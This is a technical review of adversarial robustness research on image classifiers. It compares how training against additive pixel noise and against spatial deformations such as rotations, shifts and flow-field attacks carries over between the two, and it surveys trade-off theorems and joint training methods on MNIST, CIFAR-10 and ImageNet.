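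L∞ training left the CIFAR-10 network almost as vulnerable as before. It made the MNIST network more vulnerable, mainly because the trained network failed on shifted images. Under the gradient attack, however, the L∞-trained MNIST network appeared slightly more robust than the ordinary one.

This casts doubt on the low success rates in the ADef experiment. The deformations available to ADef include uniform shifts. Shifts alone caused the L∞-trained MNIST network to misclassify about two-thirds of the digits, yet ADef succeeded on only 6.67% of digits on the PGD-trained MNIST-A. The comparison is loose, because the networks had different designs and a shift of three pixels in both directions has a T-norm of 4.24, above ADef's limit of 3. Still, it suggests that ADef missed some successful deformations. Engstrom and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of gradient search to the small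 number of variables, so it may work better with a separate displacement for every pixel than with three numbers.

Another test added a wide black border around every image so that rotation couldn't push any of the picture out of the frame. The grid search still lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network from 73.60% to 15.38%.

Training on rotations and shifts helped far more than L∞ training. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy under the grid attack rose to 97.32% on MNIST, 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. When the classifier also took a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each test picture, the best results were 98%, 82% and 56%.

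Combining a rotation and shift with an L∞ perturbation reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses each caused alone. The researchers concluded that robustness to one kind of attack is largely independent of robustness to the other.

### Larger tests with a range of budgets

The experiments from 2018 used one budget per attack, which can mislead. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, each at several budgets, and tested every network against every attack. Their deformation attack, Elastic, is a variant of stAdv. It smooths a displacement field with a Gaussian filter and finds the field with PGD under a fixed limit, so its strength can be set exactly.

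Networks trained against the Elastic attack did better against it than against the other attacks. As the training limit rose to 4 and beyond, accuracy generally increased against strong Elastic attacks and fell against every other type of attack. This pattern held over the whole range of budgets, so it does not depend on which size of displacement is treated as equivalent to a given pixel change.

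The same group built a benchmark from this idea. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests a network on six attacks that its designers should not have used in training: Elastic, an L1 attack (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), an attack on the compressed form of the image, and adversarial fog, snow and striped noise. For each attack, the score is

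score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 100 means that the network does as well against the attack as networks trained specifically against it. The benchmark averages the six scores.

| L∞ budget in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against L∞ | Mean score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
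| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate L∞ training triples the mean score against unseen attacks, so some protection carries over. As the training perturbation limit rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the network keeps improving against L∞ attacks but gets worse against the unseen ones. Choosing a network by L∞ robustness alone would therefore favor one that is less robust to unseen attacks. Elastic is only one of the six attacks, so the decline can't be attributed to deformations alone.

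L2 training did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. But one L2-trained network seemed to resist the Elastic attack well when the displacements were small and failed when they were large, so testing at a single budget is not enough.

Some gains came without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's score against the Elastic attack from 24.9 to 38.8 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images.

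### Two deformation attacks, two answers

In 2025, Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack at a time and tested each network against twelve attacks. They used a wide ResNet, an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the Elastic attack from a later version of ImageNet-UA. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the networks. It includes Gabor, a striped-noise attack, for comparison because Gabor resembles neither small L∞ changes nor deformations.

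| Trained on | Clean | Under L∞ | Under stAdv | Under Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 51.00% |
| L2 | 91.08% | 29.38% | 0.79% | 45.13% |
| stAdv | 87.12% | 0.07% | 56.22% | 76.02% |
| Elastic | 94.06% | 0.02% | 7.50% | 79.47% |
| Gabor | 94.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.31% |

The L∞-trained network was as accurate under Elastic as under the attack it had trained on, although Elastic was strong enough to reduce the Gabor-trained network's accuracy to 2.31%. But stAdv fooled the L∞-trained network on nearly all images, so whether additive training protects against deformations depends on the deformation.

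Even training on deformations has this problem. The stAdv-trained network resisted Elastic, but the Elastic-trained network had only 7.50% accuracy under stAdv. A likely reason is that Elastic smooths its flow field, so neighbouring pixels move together, while stAdv can also jumble pixels within a small region. Images made with stAdv would then contain both smooth and fine-grained movement, and those made with Elastic only the smooth kind, which would explain why protection carries over only from stAdv to Elastic. Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

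The result for L∞ training is far worse than the 2018 figures. stAdv fooled the 2025 network on about 93% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly, and on about 83% in the second run, compared with 31.6% for the PGD-trained wide ResNet in the stAdv paper. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacker's goal, because any wrong label counts as a success in the newer test. The difference is also consistent with the suspicion that the older test used pictures computed on undefended networks.

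The strength of stAdv in the newer test is slightly unclear. Dai and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 and credit it to the original paper, but that paper sets no limit and uses 0.05 as the weight on the smoothness penalty. If the limit is a fraction of the image's width, it allows shifts of up to 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10, the same as in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*.

The answer also depends on the dataset. The table compares L∞-trained networks on three datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and ImageNette has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

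| Dataset | Clean | Under L∞ | Under stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.53% and 85.93% | 50.98% and 51.44% | 6.34% and 14.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.95% | 27.61% | 9.92% |
| ImageNette | 82.52% | 56.94% | 61.32% |

On ImageNette, the L∞-trained network was more accurate under stAdv than under L∞ attacks. The displacement estimate would not have predicted this, since a budget of 8/255 covers very little movement at a strong edge. The stAdv attack was probably not too weak, because it lowered the accuracy of an L2-trained ImageNette network to 10.65%. That network had trained on a small L2 budget, and its accuracy under L∞ attacks was also low, at 7.67%. ImageNette's larger pictures and very different classes may allow an L∞-trained network to rely on coarse shapes, which small movements barely affect, but nobody has isolated the cause.

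Dai and colleagues also cite MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that several of them published in 2023. In its tests, even defences designed for unseen attacks were not highly robust across a range of attacks.

### Why training on ADef may have failed

Training on deformations can work, so ADef's poor result needs a more specific explanation. Kang and colleagues trained on Elastic and scored 91 against it, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 61% over the six budgets. Dai's stAdv-trained network kept 56.22% accuracy under stAdv on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset than MNIST.

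The first possible reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so the training pictures lie just beyond the decision boundary. The network can classify them correctly after moving the boundary a little. PGD uses its whole budget to make the loss as high as possible, as the inner maximum of the min-max formula requires. The Elastic and stAdv training in the later papers also searched for a high loss within a limit.

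Some of the training images made with ADef may also have had misleading labels. A 4 deformed to look like a 9, but still labelled 4, would teach the network the wrong boundary between the two digits. The paper does not report how many training digits changed this much.

Deformations are also harder to optimise. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang and colleagues used 30 steps per training image for the Elastic deformation attack and 10 for the other attacks, and were still not confident that 30 were enough. If ADef missed the most harmful deformations during training, the network never learned to resist them.

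None of these explanations has been tested directly. Alaifari and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on ADef and measured the outcome. An experiment that kept ADef's flow fields but scaled each one up to a fixed limit would distinguish the first explanation from the others.

A simpler reason ADef training didn't stop PGD is that a deformation cannot change a uniform area, so training on deformations doesn't teach the network to be less sensitive there. MNIST images are mostly uniform black background, and PGD can change every pixel of it by 0.3. The stAdv-trained and Elastic-trained CIFAR-10 networks failed just as completely against L∞ attacks.

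Training on elastic deformations did give slight protection against L∞ attacks in the ImageNet tests by Kang and colleagues. The trained networks scored 31 to 37, compared with 7.3 for an ordinary network, which corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 19% to 22%, up from 4%. These results don't contradict the near-zero accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because the averages include budgets as small as 1/255 and the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen label out of 99.

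### Getting more protection from additive training

Additive training protects better against unseen deformations if it also restrains the logits. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between a picture's logits before and after the attack. Their theorem gives the reason. For two attacks, with high probability,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M × average of (d₁ + d₂) + D

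where d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that each attack can move a picture's logits, M measures how steeply the loss depends on the logits, and D is an error term that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the losses must be similar.

The penalty barely affected accuracy under L∞ attacks. Random noise gave more protection against stAdv, at a price. In that version, the penalty applies to the movement of the logits when strong uniform noise is added to the picture:

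| L∞ training with | Clean | Under L∞ | Under stAdv | Under Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 51.00% |
| Penalty on attacked pictures | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 49.82% |
| Penalty on noisy pictures | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 49.21% |

None of these networks was trained on deformations. The theorem doesn't guarantee the improvement, because the penalty directly reduces only the movement caused by the additive attack or the noise. The bound also includes the movement caused by the deformation, which could remain large.

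The stAdv test used 20 steps of gradient search. A penalty that flattens the logits could make this search less effective without removing the deformations that fool the classifier, as happened with rotations on MNIST. A test with random or exhaustive search would show how much of the gain from 6.34% to 42.25% is real.

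## Proofs that robustness to one kind can cost robustness to the other

In those experiments, networks that became robust to one kind of attack usually gained less robustness to the other. Better training might fix this, but only if a classifier can be robust to both kinds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in one simple artificial problem no classifier can be robust to both.

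### One strong feature and many weak ones

They adapted the problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), in which Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used it to show that robustness to L∞ noise can cost accuracy on clean data. Each "image" is a grid of d + 1 numbers. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to recover it from the numbers:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²)

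x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and α is a constant that sets how informative the features are about the label. With α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature x₀ is centred on 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Each weak feature is centred on 0.14 or −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right only 56% of the time. But the sign of the sum of all 200 weak features is also right 97.7% of the time, so a classifier can rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones on clean images.

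L∞ noise with ε = 2η = 0.28 can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.14 to −0.14, where the opposite label would put it. The same noise moves the centre of x₀ only from 1 to 0.72, and x₀ then has the wrong sign about 8% of the time.

A rotation or shift moves x₀ to one of N positions. It also rearranges the weak features, but this doesn't change their statistics because they all follow the same normal distribution. A classifier that adds up only the weak features outside those N positions is therefore immune to the attack. With N = 49, it is wrong about 4% of the time.

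Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 states that for every classifier

½ · (error under L∞ noise + error under rotation-translation) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) is a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√N. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers 1 has an average error of ½. When N is large, no classifier can do much better.

### Why one classifier can't use both sources

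Combining the two good classifiers doesn't help, because they disagree on attacked images. Suppose x₀ indicates label 1 and the weak features indicate −1. Either the label is 1 and noise has overridden the weak features, or the label is −1 and a shift has replaced x₀ with a misleading value. The two cases look almost the same, so any rule that classifies one correctly misclassifies the other.

The proof is simplest for two additive attacks. An L1 budget of 2, which limits the total size of all changes, is enough to flip x₀ without changing anything else. Noise on images with label 1 then produces the same distribution as the L1 attack on images with label −1, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1. The conflict therefore arises whenever two attacks override different features and the classifier can't distinguish the attacks, even if neither is a deformation.

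Shifts are harder to analyse because they can't change any value. The attacker has to find a weak feature that looks like a strong feature of the wrong label and move it into the place of x₀. This is easy when many positions are in reach. For an image with label 1 and the settings above, about 6 of the 48 weak features in reach are below −1. The true x₀ ends up among the weak features, where one more value near 1 is hard to notice. The attack still leaves a slight statistical trace, which accounts for the 1/√N term. The theorem also needs the spread in x₀, since a strong feature that was always exactly 1 or −1 would be easy to find again after the move.

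### What 49 positions imply

Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and 1/√49 is about 0.14. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this number. With a constant of 1, the average error would be at least 0.36, but with a constant of 3.5 the bound would be zero, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a positive average error at N = 49.

Tramèr and Boneh filled this gap with a simulation of 100,000 samples, for α = 2 and d of at least 200. They estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks, although a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%. A single classifier's two accuracies therefore add up to at most about 115%. If it is 92% accurate under noise, it is at most about 23% accurate under shifts.

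These figures depend on the noise budget ε as well as on N. The trade-off is severe only when the noise is strong enough to cancel the weak features. If ε were η/2 instead of 2η, the weak features would keep half their signal, and on a large grid a classifier that added them up would be about 84% accurate under noise and 98% accurate under shifts.

### Attackers who combine both kinds

An attacker who has both kinds available can use them in several ways:

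| Attacker | What the attacker may do to each image |
|---|---|
| Union | Use whichever attack does more damage, at its full budget |
| Affine | Use both, but split the budget: a share β for one and 1 − β for the other |
| Composite | Use both, each at its full budget |

Each attacker in the table can do everything the one above it can. The union attacker's success rate is at least the average over the two attacks, so the bound in Theorem 2 applies to all three attackers.

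Against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two Lp attacks (additive attacks whose budget is measured in a norm such as L∞, L1 or L2) is no more effective than using the stronger attack alone (Tramèr and Boneh, Claim 3). If one attack lowers the score by 3 and the other by 5, an even split lowers it by 4, and no split lowers it by more than 5. The claim also holds for a network that is linear throughout both budgets around each image.

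It can fail for other networks. In the same toy problem with slightly different budgets, Tramèr and Boneh built a non-linear classifier that misclassifies at most 35% of images under the union of L∞ and L1 attacks. But the affine attacker can use two-thirds of the L∞ budget to cancel the weak features and a third of the L1 budget to set x₀ to zero. Nothing in the image then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

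Mixing L∞ noise with a spatial change is stronger than the union even against linear classifiers. Theorem 4 proves this for the toy problem when N exceeds 2, all weights are positive and x₀ has the largest weight. Let E be the most that full-strength noise can lower the score, and take an image whose score is 1.1E. Suppose that the most damaging spatial change swaps x₀ with the next position and also lowers the score by E. Each attack alone leaves a score of 0.1E, so the label survives. But a move to the next position uses only 2 of the 49 positions, about 4% of the spatial budget, which leaves 96% of the noise budget. The score falls to

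1.1E − E − 0.96E = −0.86E

and the label changes. Noise loses strength in proportion to its budget, but a spatial change doesn't, because a short move can do as much damage as a long one. The theorem shows that some images fall only to the mixed attack. It doesn't say how common they are.

### Both attacks at full strength

Rowe and colleagues object that a shared budget weakens the attacker for no good reason, since people see no difference when faint noise is added to a shifted picture. They studied the composite attacker in nearly the same toy problem, with x₀ equal to y with probability p and to −y otherwise. They proved that no linear classifier can be more than 50% accurate if ε = 2η, η is at least 1/√d and N = d/8. Without an attack, a linear classifier can be more than 99% accurate.

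The proof works out what the best linear classifier must look like. It gives no weight to positions that x₀ can't reach, because noise makes the features there point to the wrong label. It gives equal weight to the positions in reach, because otherwise the attacker would move x₀ to the one with the least weight. The score is then a plain sum over N positions. When x₀ has the right sign, it contributes 1 − 2η, and each of the N − 1 weak features contributes −η on average:

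mean score = 1 − η(N + 1)

For a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, η is 1/28 and N is 98, so the mean score is about −2.5 and the classifier is wrong more often than right. (The paper states the theorem for d of at least 24. A small slip in the algebra means that it needs at least 47, which makes no difference for images.)

An eighth of all pixels is a large spatial budget, equivalent to shifts of about 4.5 pixels in each direction on an MNIST digit and about 39 pixels on a 224 × 224 photograph. But the mean score is also negative for the usual 49 positions on any grid of fewer than 2,500 pixels, which includes grids the size of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

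Theorem 2 covers every kind of classifier, so deep networks probably cannot escape the limit, at least in the version of the problem where x₀ has some spread, although Rowe and colleagues suggest that they may. Tramèr and Boneh's estimate puts the maximum accuracy of any network against the composite attacker at about 57.5% when α = 2 and N = 49.

### How far the proofs reach

Tramèr and Boneh warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data and doesn't prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. They suspect that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some of the distribution's properties.

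The strong evidence in the toy image is in a single pixel, x₀, and nothing around that pixel identifies it, so a classifier cannot recognise it after a shift. In a photograph of a dog, a shift moves the eyes, ears and outline together, and a network can still recognise an ear by its shape when it is three pixels to the left.

The proofs also replace rotations and shifts with swaps of individual pixels. Rowe and colleagues call this realistic for rotations that copy the nearest pixel without blending, but it is less realistic for the bilinear interpolation that most attacks use.

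None of the theorems covers the smooth flow fields of stAdv and ADef, and the argument doesn't extend to them directly because it requires a spatial attack that leaves the weak features' statistics unchanged. An attacker who could choose a separate displacement for every pixel could replace each value with the lowest in the 3×3 block around it. The lowest of nine independent values from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.5, which would overwhelm a weak signal of 0.14. Deformations would then destroy both sources of evidence, and no classifier could gain robustness to them by giving up robustness to noise. A smoothness requirement would limit such an attacker, but nobody has worked out by how much.

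For smooth deformations, the evidence comes from experiments like those of Kang and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues, where the results depended on the attack and the dataset.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives a condition for the related trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The condition depends only on the distances between the classes, not on the model, which suggests that the data also matter.

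### Later results for and against a trade-off

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, replaced the spatial attacker with random rotations and shifts. In their version of the toy problem x₀ stays in place and gives the right label with probability p, while the transformation rearranges the weak features, whose signs follow a fixed pattern. They proved that for any classifier

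accuracy under noise ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · accuracy under random transformations

If p is 0.6, a classifier with 90% accuracy under transformations has at most 40% under noise, but if p is 0.95, one with 97% under transformations could still have 94.9% under noise. A classifier that reads only the strong feature, x₀, is right with probability p under both transformations and noise, so the trade-off is severe only when that feature is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high. In their *Supplementary Material*, they acknowledge a gap between the trade-off they proved and the gradual one they measured in trained networks.

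Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, found a related conflict in data with no randomness. One class is a bright dot (value 1) on a grey background of zeros, and the other is a dark dot (value −1) on the same background. A linear classifier that must give every shifted copy the same label can use only the average brightness. On a 28 × 28 image, an attacker can erase the difference in average brightness by changing each pixel by 1/784, or about 0.0013. Without the shift requirement, the attacker would have to remove the dot, a change of 1. Singla and colleagues proved that a two-layer convolutional network of infinite width, trained on the two images, learns the same boundary as the shift-invariant linear classifier.

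Not every shift-invariant classifier is this fragile. For example, a classifier can add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and use the sign of the sum as the label. It labels every shifted copy correctly and withstands any change below 0.5 per pixel. The fragility comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary, which this kind of training produces.

More recent experiments indicate the opposite, that building rotation symmetry into a network can help it resist additive attacks. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, built networks from rotation-equivariant layers, whose output turns along with the picture. Without adversarial training, a ten-layer version was 64.96% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD with ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Their theory supports this result less than they suggest, because it proves that the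 gradient has the same length at every rotated copy of a picture, not that the gradient is short. They also attacked the networks only with FGSM and PGD, and a stronger attack might find more errors. On blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures, accuracy under attack at the same ε rose from 7.3% to 13.6% with a rotation branch, but fell to 3.0% with a scale branch as well.

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, question the assumption that a classifier can't tell which type of attack was used. They prove, for a toy task of their own, that different types of attack leave distinguishable traces. Their defence first identifies the type, then passes the image to a network trained against that type. An attacker who hides the type has less freedom to fool the second network. They report gains against both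 additive and spatial attacks.

Such a pipeline is still a classifier, so it can't beat the bounds in Tramèr and Boneh's problem, where the two attacks produce nearly identical distributions. The toy task in Maini and colleagues' proof must therefore differ from that problem in its data or its budgets. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two problems real pictures resemble more. In September 2026, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* still said that existing approaches, including training on several types of attack, brought limited gains.

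## Training meant to cover both kinds

The most direct way to cover both kinds of attack is to use both during training. Tramèr and Boneh did this, and their networks resisted the combination of noise and rotations far better than networks trained on only one of them, but resisted each attack less well than a network trained on that attack alone. Later methods apply both attacks to the same image, train on any change that a viewer would miss, or update a network already in use to resist each new attack.

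### Turning two attacks into one loss

For every training picture, Tramèr and Boneh run each attack against the current network and record the loss. Their "max" scheme trains only on the version with the highest loss, while their "average" scheme trains on all versions and averages the losses. Suppose two pictures produce these losses:

| Picture | Loss under L∞ noise | Loss under rotation and shift | Loss in the max scheme | Loss in the average scheme |
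|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If noise does more damage to a picture than rotation, the max scheme trains only on the noisy version. This approximates the error rate against the union attacker, who uses the more damaging attack on each picture. The average scheme approximates the mean of the error rates under noise and rotation. Both schemes run every attack on every picture, so training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

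### The price of covering noise and rotations

The networks were trained on L∞ noise and on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. The noise budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Training used PGD for the noise and the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. The tests used only these two kinds of attack, but with a more thorough search that included 100-step PGD with at least 20 restarts, a gradient-free attack on MNIST, and a full grid of rotations and shifts. All of these attacks ran directly on the defended networks.

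| Dataset | Trained on | Accuracy under the union | Mean accuracy over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ noise | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| | Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| | Both, average scheme | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| | Both, max scheme | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| | No trade-off (hypothetical) | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ noise | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| | Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| | Both, average scheme | 65.2% | 73.0% |
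| | Both, max scheme | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| | No trade-off (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 76.8% |

The hypothetical network is as accurate as each specialist under that specialist's own attack, and its errors under the two attacks overlap as much as possible. Under the union of the attacks, the max scheme was less accurate than this network by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10, within the 5 to 10 points that Tramèr and Boneh give as the usual loss. On MNIST, most of the loss came from rotations and shifts. The max network was 89.6% accurate under noise, compared with 91.4% for the noise specialist, but 85.6% accurate under rotations and shifts, compared with 94.6% for the rotation-and-shift specialist.

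The loss is consistent with the trade-off theorems, but some of it comes from the training. Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks classified every attacked training picture correctly and then failed on new ones, so they may have memorised the training set. The average scheme also failed to find a better solution, which would have matched the hypothetical network's mean accuracy. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its border, so a program could check for them and pass the picture to the right specialist.

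An attacker who splits the budget between the two kinds lowers accuracy more than one who uses only one kind. Tramèr and Boneh drew random rotations and shifts at a fraction of full strength, used the rest of the budget for noise, and kept the worst result. Accuracy of the max networks fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing two additive attacks, L∞ and L1, lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about three points more than their union did.

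Joint training can also make a network look more robust than it is. An MNIST network trained with the max scheme on three additive attacks kept at least 71.8% accuracy under each L2 attack that follows the gradient, but 59.7% under one that doesn't. The network had learned filters that respond only to pixel values above a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and changing a black pixel has no effect until its value crosses the threshold, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a larger change would work. The same filters appear in MNIST networks trained on L∞ noise alone. ADef also follows gradients, so these filters may have contributed to its low success rates on PGD-trained MNIST networks.

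### Bending a picture and adding noise to it

Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, in *Joint Adversarial Training*, put both perturbations into every training picture:

attacked picture = x∘(id + τ) + δ

The attack used in training limits the T-norm of the flow field τ to 1% of the image's width, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, and the L∞ norm of the noise δ to 8/255. Each step first updates the flow, then recomputes the gradient on the deformed image and updates the noise. To update the flow, the attack rescales the gradient at each pixel to length 1 and multiplies it by the step size, so a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) times the step size. This rescaling is the two-dimensional counterpart of taking the sign in FGSM.

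The order of these calculations mattered. When Zhang and Wang updated both from a single gradient, accuracy under the combined attack was 23.8%, compared with 53.1% for the two-stage version. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained with one attack step per picture:

| Trained on | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Deformation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
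| Deformations | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Both together | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Here joint training does better against each kind of attack than training on that kind alone. This seems to contradict Tramèr and Boneh, but the tests were much weaker than theirs. All the attacks in the table ran on the defended networks, but for only 20 steps. With 100 steps of PGD, the joint network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. Its accuracy under FGSM was 88.7%, and such a wide gap between single-step and multi-step attacks is a known warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. The version with a single gradient was even more accurate on FGSM images (95.5%) than on clean ones (91.8%).

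When training used several attack steps per picture, the joint network's advantage over the specialists was less consistent. It was 50.4% accurate under PGD, compared with 44.9% for ordinary PGD training, but its 60.2% accuracy under deformations was ten points below the deformation specialist's. Its clean accuracy was only 76.4%. The comparison with ordinary PGD training is uneven, because the joint network trained for three times as many passes and used softened labels. The deformations were small, at a tenth of ADef's three-pixel limit, so the results provide little evidence about larger ones.

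### Choosing a different attack for each picture

Rowe and colleagues built their defence on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and others published in 2019. TRADES minimises

loss on the clean picture + β × largest gap between the predictions for the clean and the attacked picture

where β sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy. Their version, TRADES-All, picks at random for each training picture between L∞ noise, a rotation and shift, and a composite attack that applies both at full strength. They compared it with TRADES networks trained on each of these alone and with one trained on the union by the max scheme. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 and a noise budget of about 8/255:

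| Trained on | Clean | L∞ noise | Rotation and shift | Union | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.91% | 0.00% | 81.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Union | 84.72% | 50.66% | 77.39% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Composite | 82.77% | 39.84% | 68.01% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| TRADES-All | 83.65% | 49.45% | 76.01% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

The network trained on the union lost only about three points of accuracy under the union attack, less than the gap that Tramèr and Boneh found. But it had almost no robustness when noise and movement were combined. TRADES-All more than doubled the union network's accuracy in that case and lost less than a point under the union attack. It also took about 30 hours to train, compared with 50 for the union network and 35 for training on noise alone, because a third of its training images needed no PGD.

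Surprisingly, training on the composite attack alone defended against it less well than TRADES-All did. Rowe and colleagues found that TRADES-All's logits moved less under plain rotations and shifts than those of the other networks trained against noise, and they suggest that this stability helps. Each method had only one training run at each β, so chance may explain some of the difference. When β rose from 3 to 6, the composite-trained network's accuracy under the composite attack fell from 25.79% to 19.40%, while TRADES-All's rose slightly.

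The noise test was strong because it ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack on the defended networks. The spatial test tried 300 combinations of rotation and shift. For the composite attack, the researchers first chose the most damaging combination and then added noise only to that one. Another combination might have done more damage once noise was added, so 35.33% is an upper limit. The researchers did not hold out any type of attack, and none of their tests used a flow field.

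### Training on anything a viewer would miss

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided naming either kind of attack. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may change a picture in any way, provided that it stays close to the original by LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's internal responses. At every position in each layer used, the network produces a list of responses. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, weights the layers by their size, joins everything into one long vector φ(x), and takes the ordinary distance between the vectors of two pictures:

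d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

For a position with two responses, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a change to the image doubles both responses to (6, 8), the scaled list is the same and the distance is zero. If the change swaps them to (4, 3), the scaled list is (0.8, 0.6) and the distance is about 0.28. LPIPS therefore depends on the pattern of responses rather than their strength. A slightly shifted edge can have a small LPIPS distance even though it changes some pixels completely.

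Their visibility study tested whether this distance matches human judgement by asking viewers to compare original photographs with attacked versions. It used seven attacks at three budgets each. When computed from the responses of AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that viewers called different. Even when computed from a network with random weights, the distance matched human judgement better than the L2 norm did.

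To find the worst picture within a distance ε, the attack maximises

(highest wrong logit − correct logit) − λ · max(0, d − ε)

The second term is zero while the picture stays within the limit, and the attack raises λ if the picture ends up outside. Training uses a faster version of the attack that does not strictly enforce the limit. The attack can measure distance with AlexNet or with the network being trained.

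The table compares this training on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training on one attack or on four: L∞ at 8/255, L2, stAdv and recolouring. The perceptual networks were not trained on any of these four attacks. The last column shows accuracy under the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), the full-strength version of the attack above, using AlexNet to measure the distance.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | stAdv | Union of four | LPA |
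|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| stAdv only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four attacks, random choice | 85.2% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Four attacks, average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Four attacks, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

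With four attacks, the max scheme loses 23 points of accuracy under L∞ noise and 14 under stAdv, more than the 5 to 10 points lost with two attacks. Perceptual training is slightly more accurate under the union and takes a quarter of the time. Training on all attacks by the max or average scheme took too much compute on 100 classes of ImageNet. There, the perceptual network with its own distance was 45.0% accurate under L∞ noise at 4/255 and 51.3% under stAdv. Its accuracy under the union of five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on a single attack.

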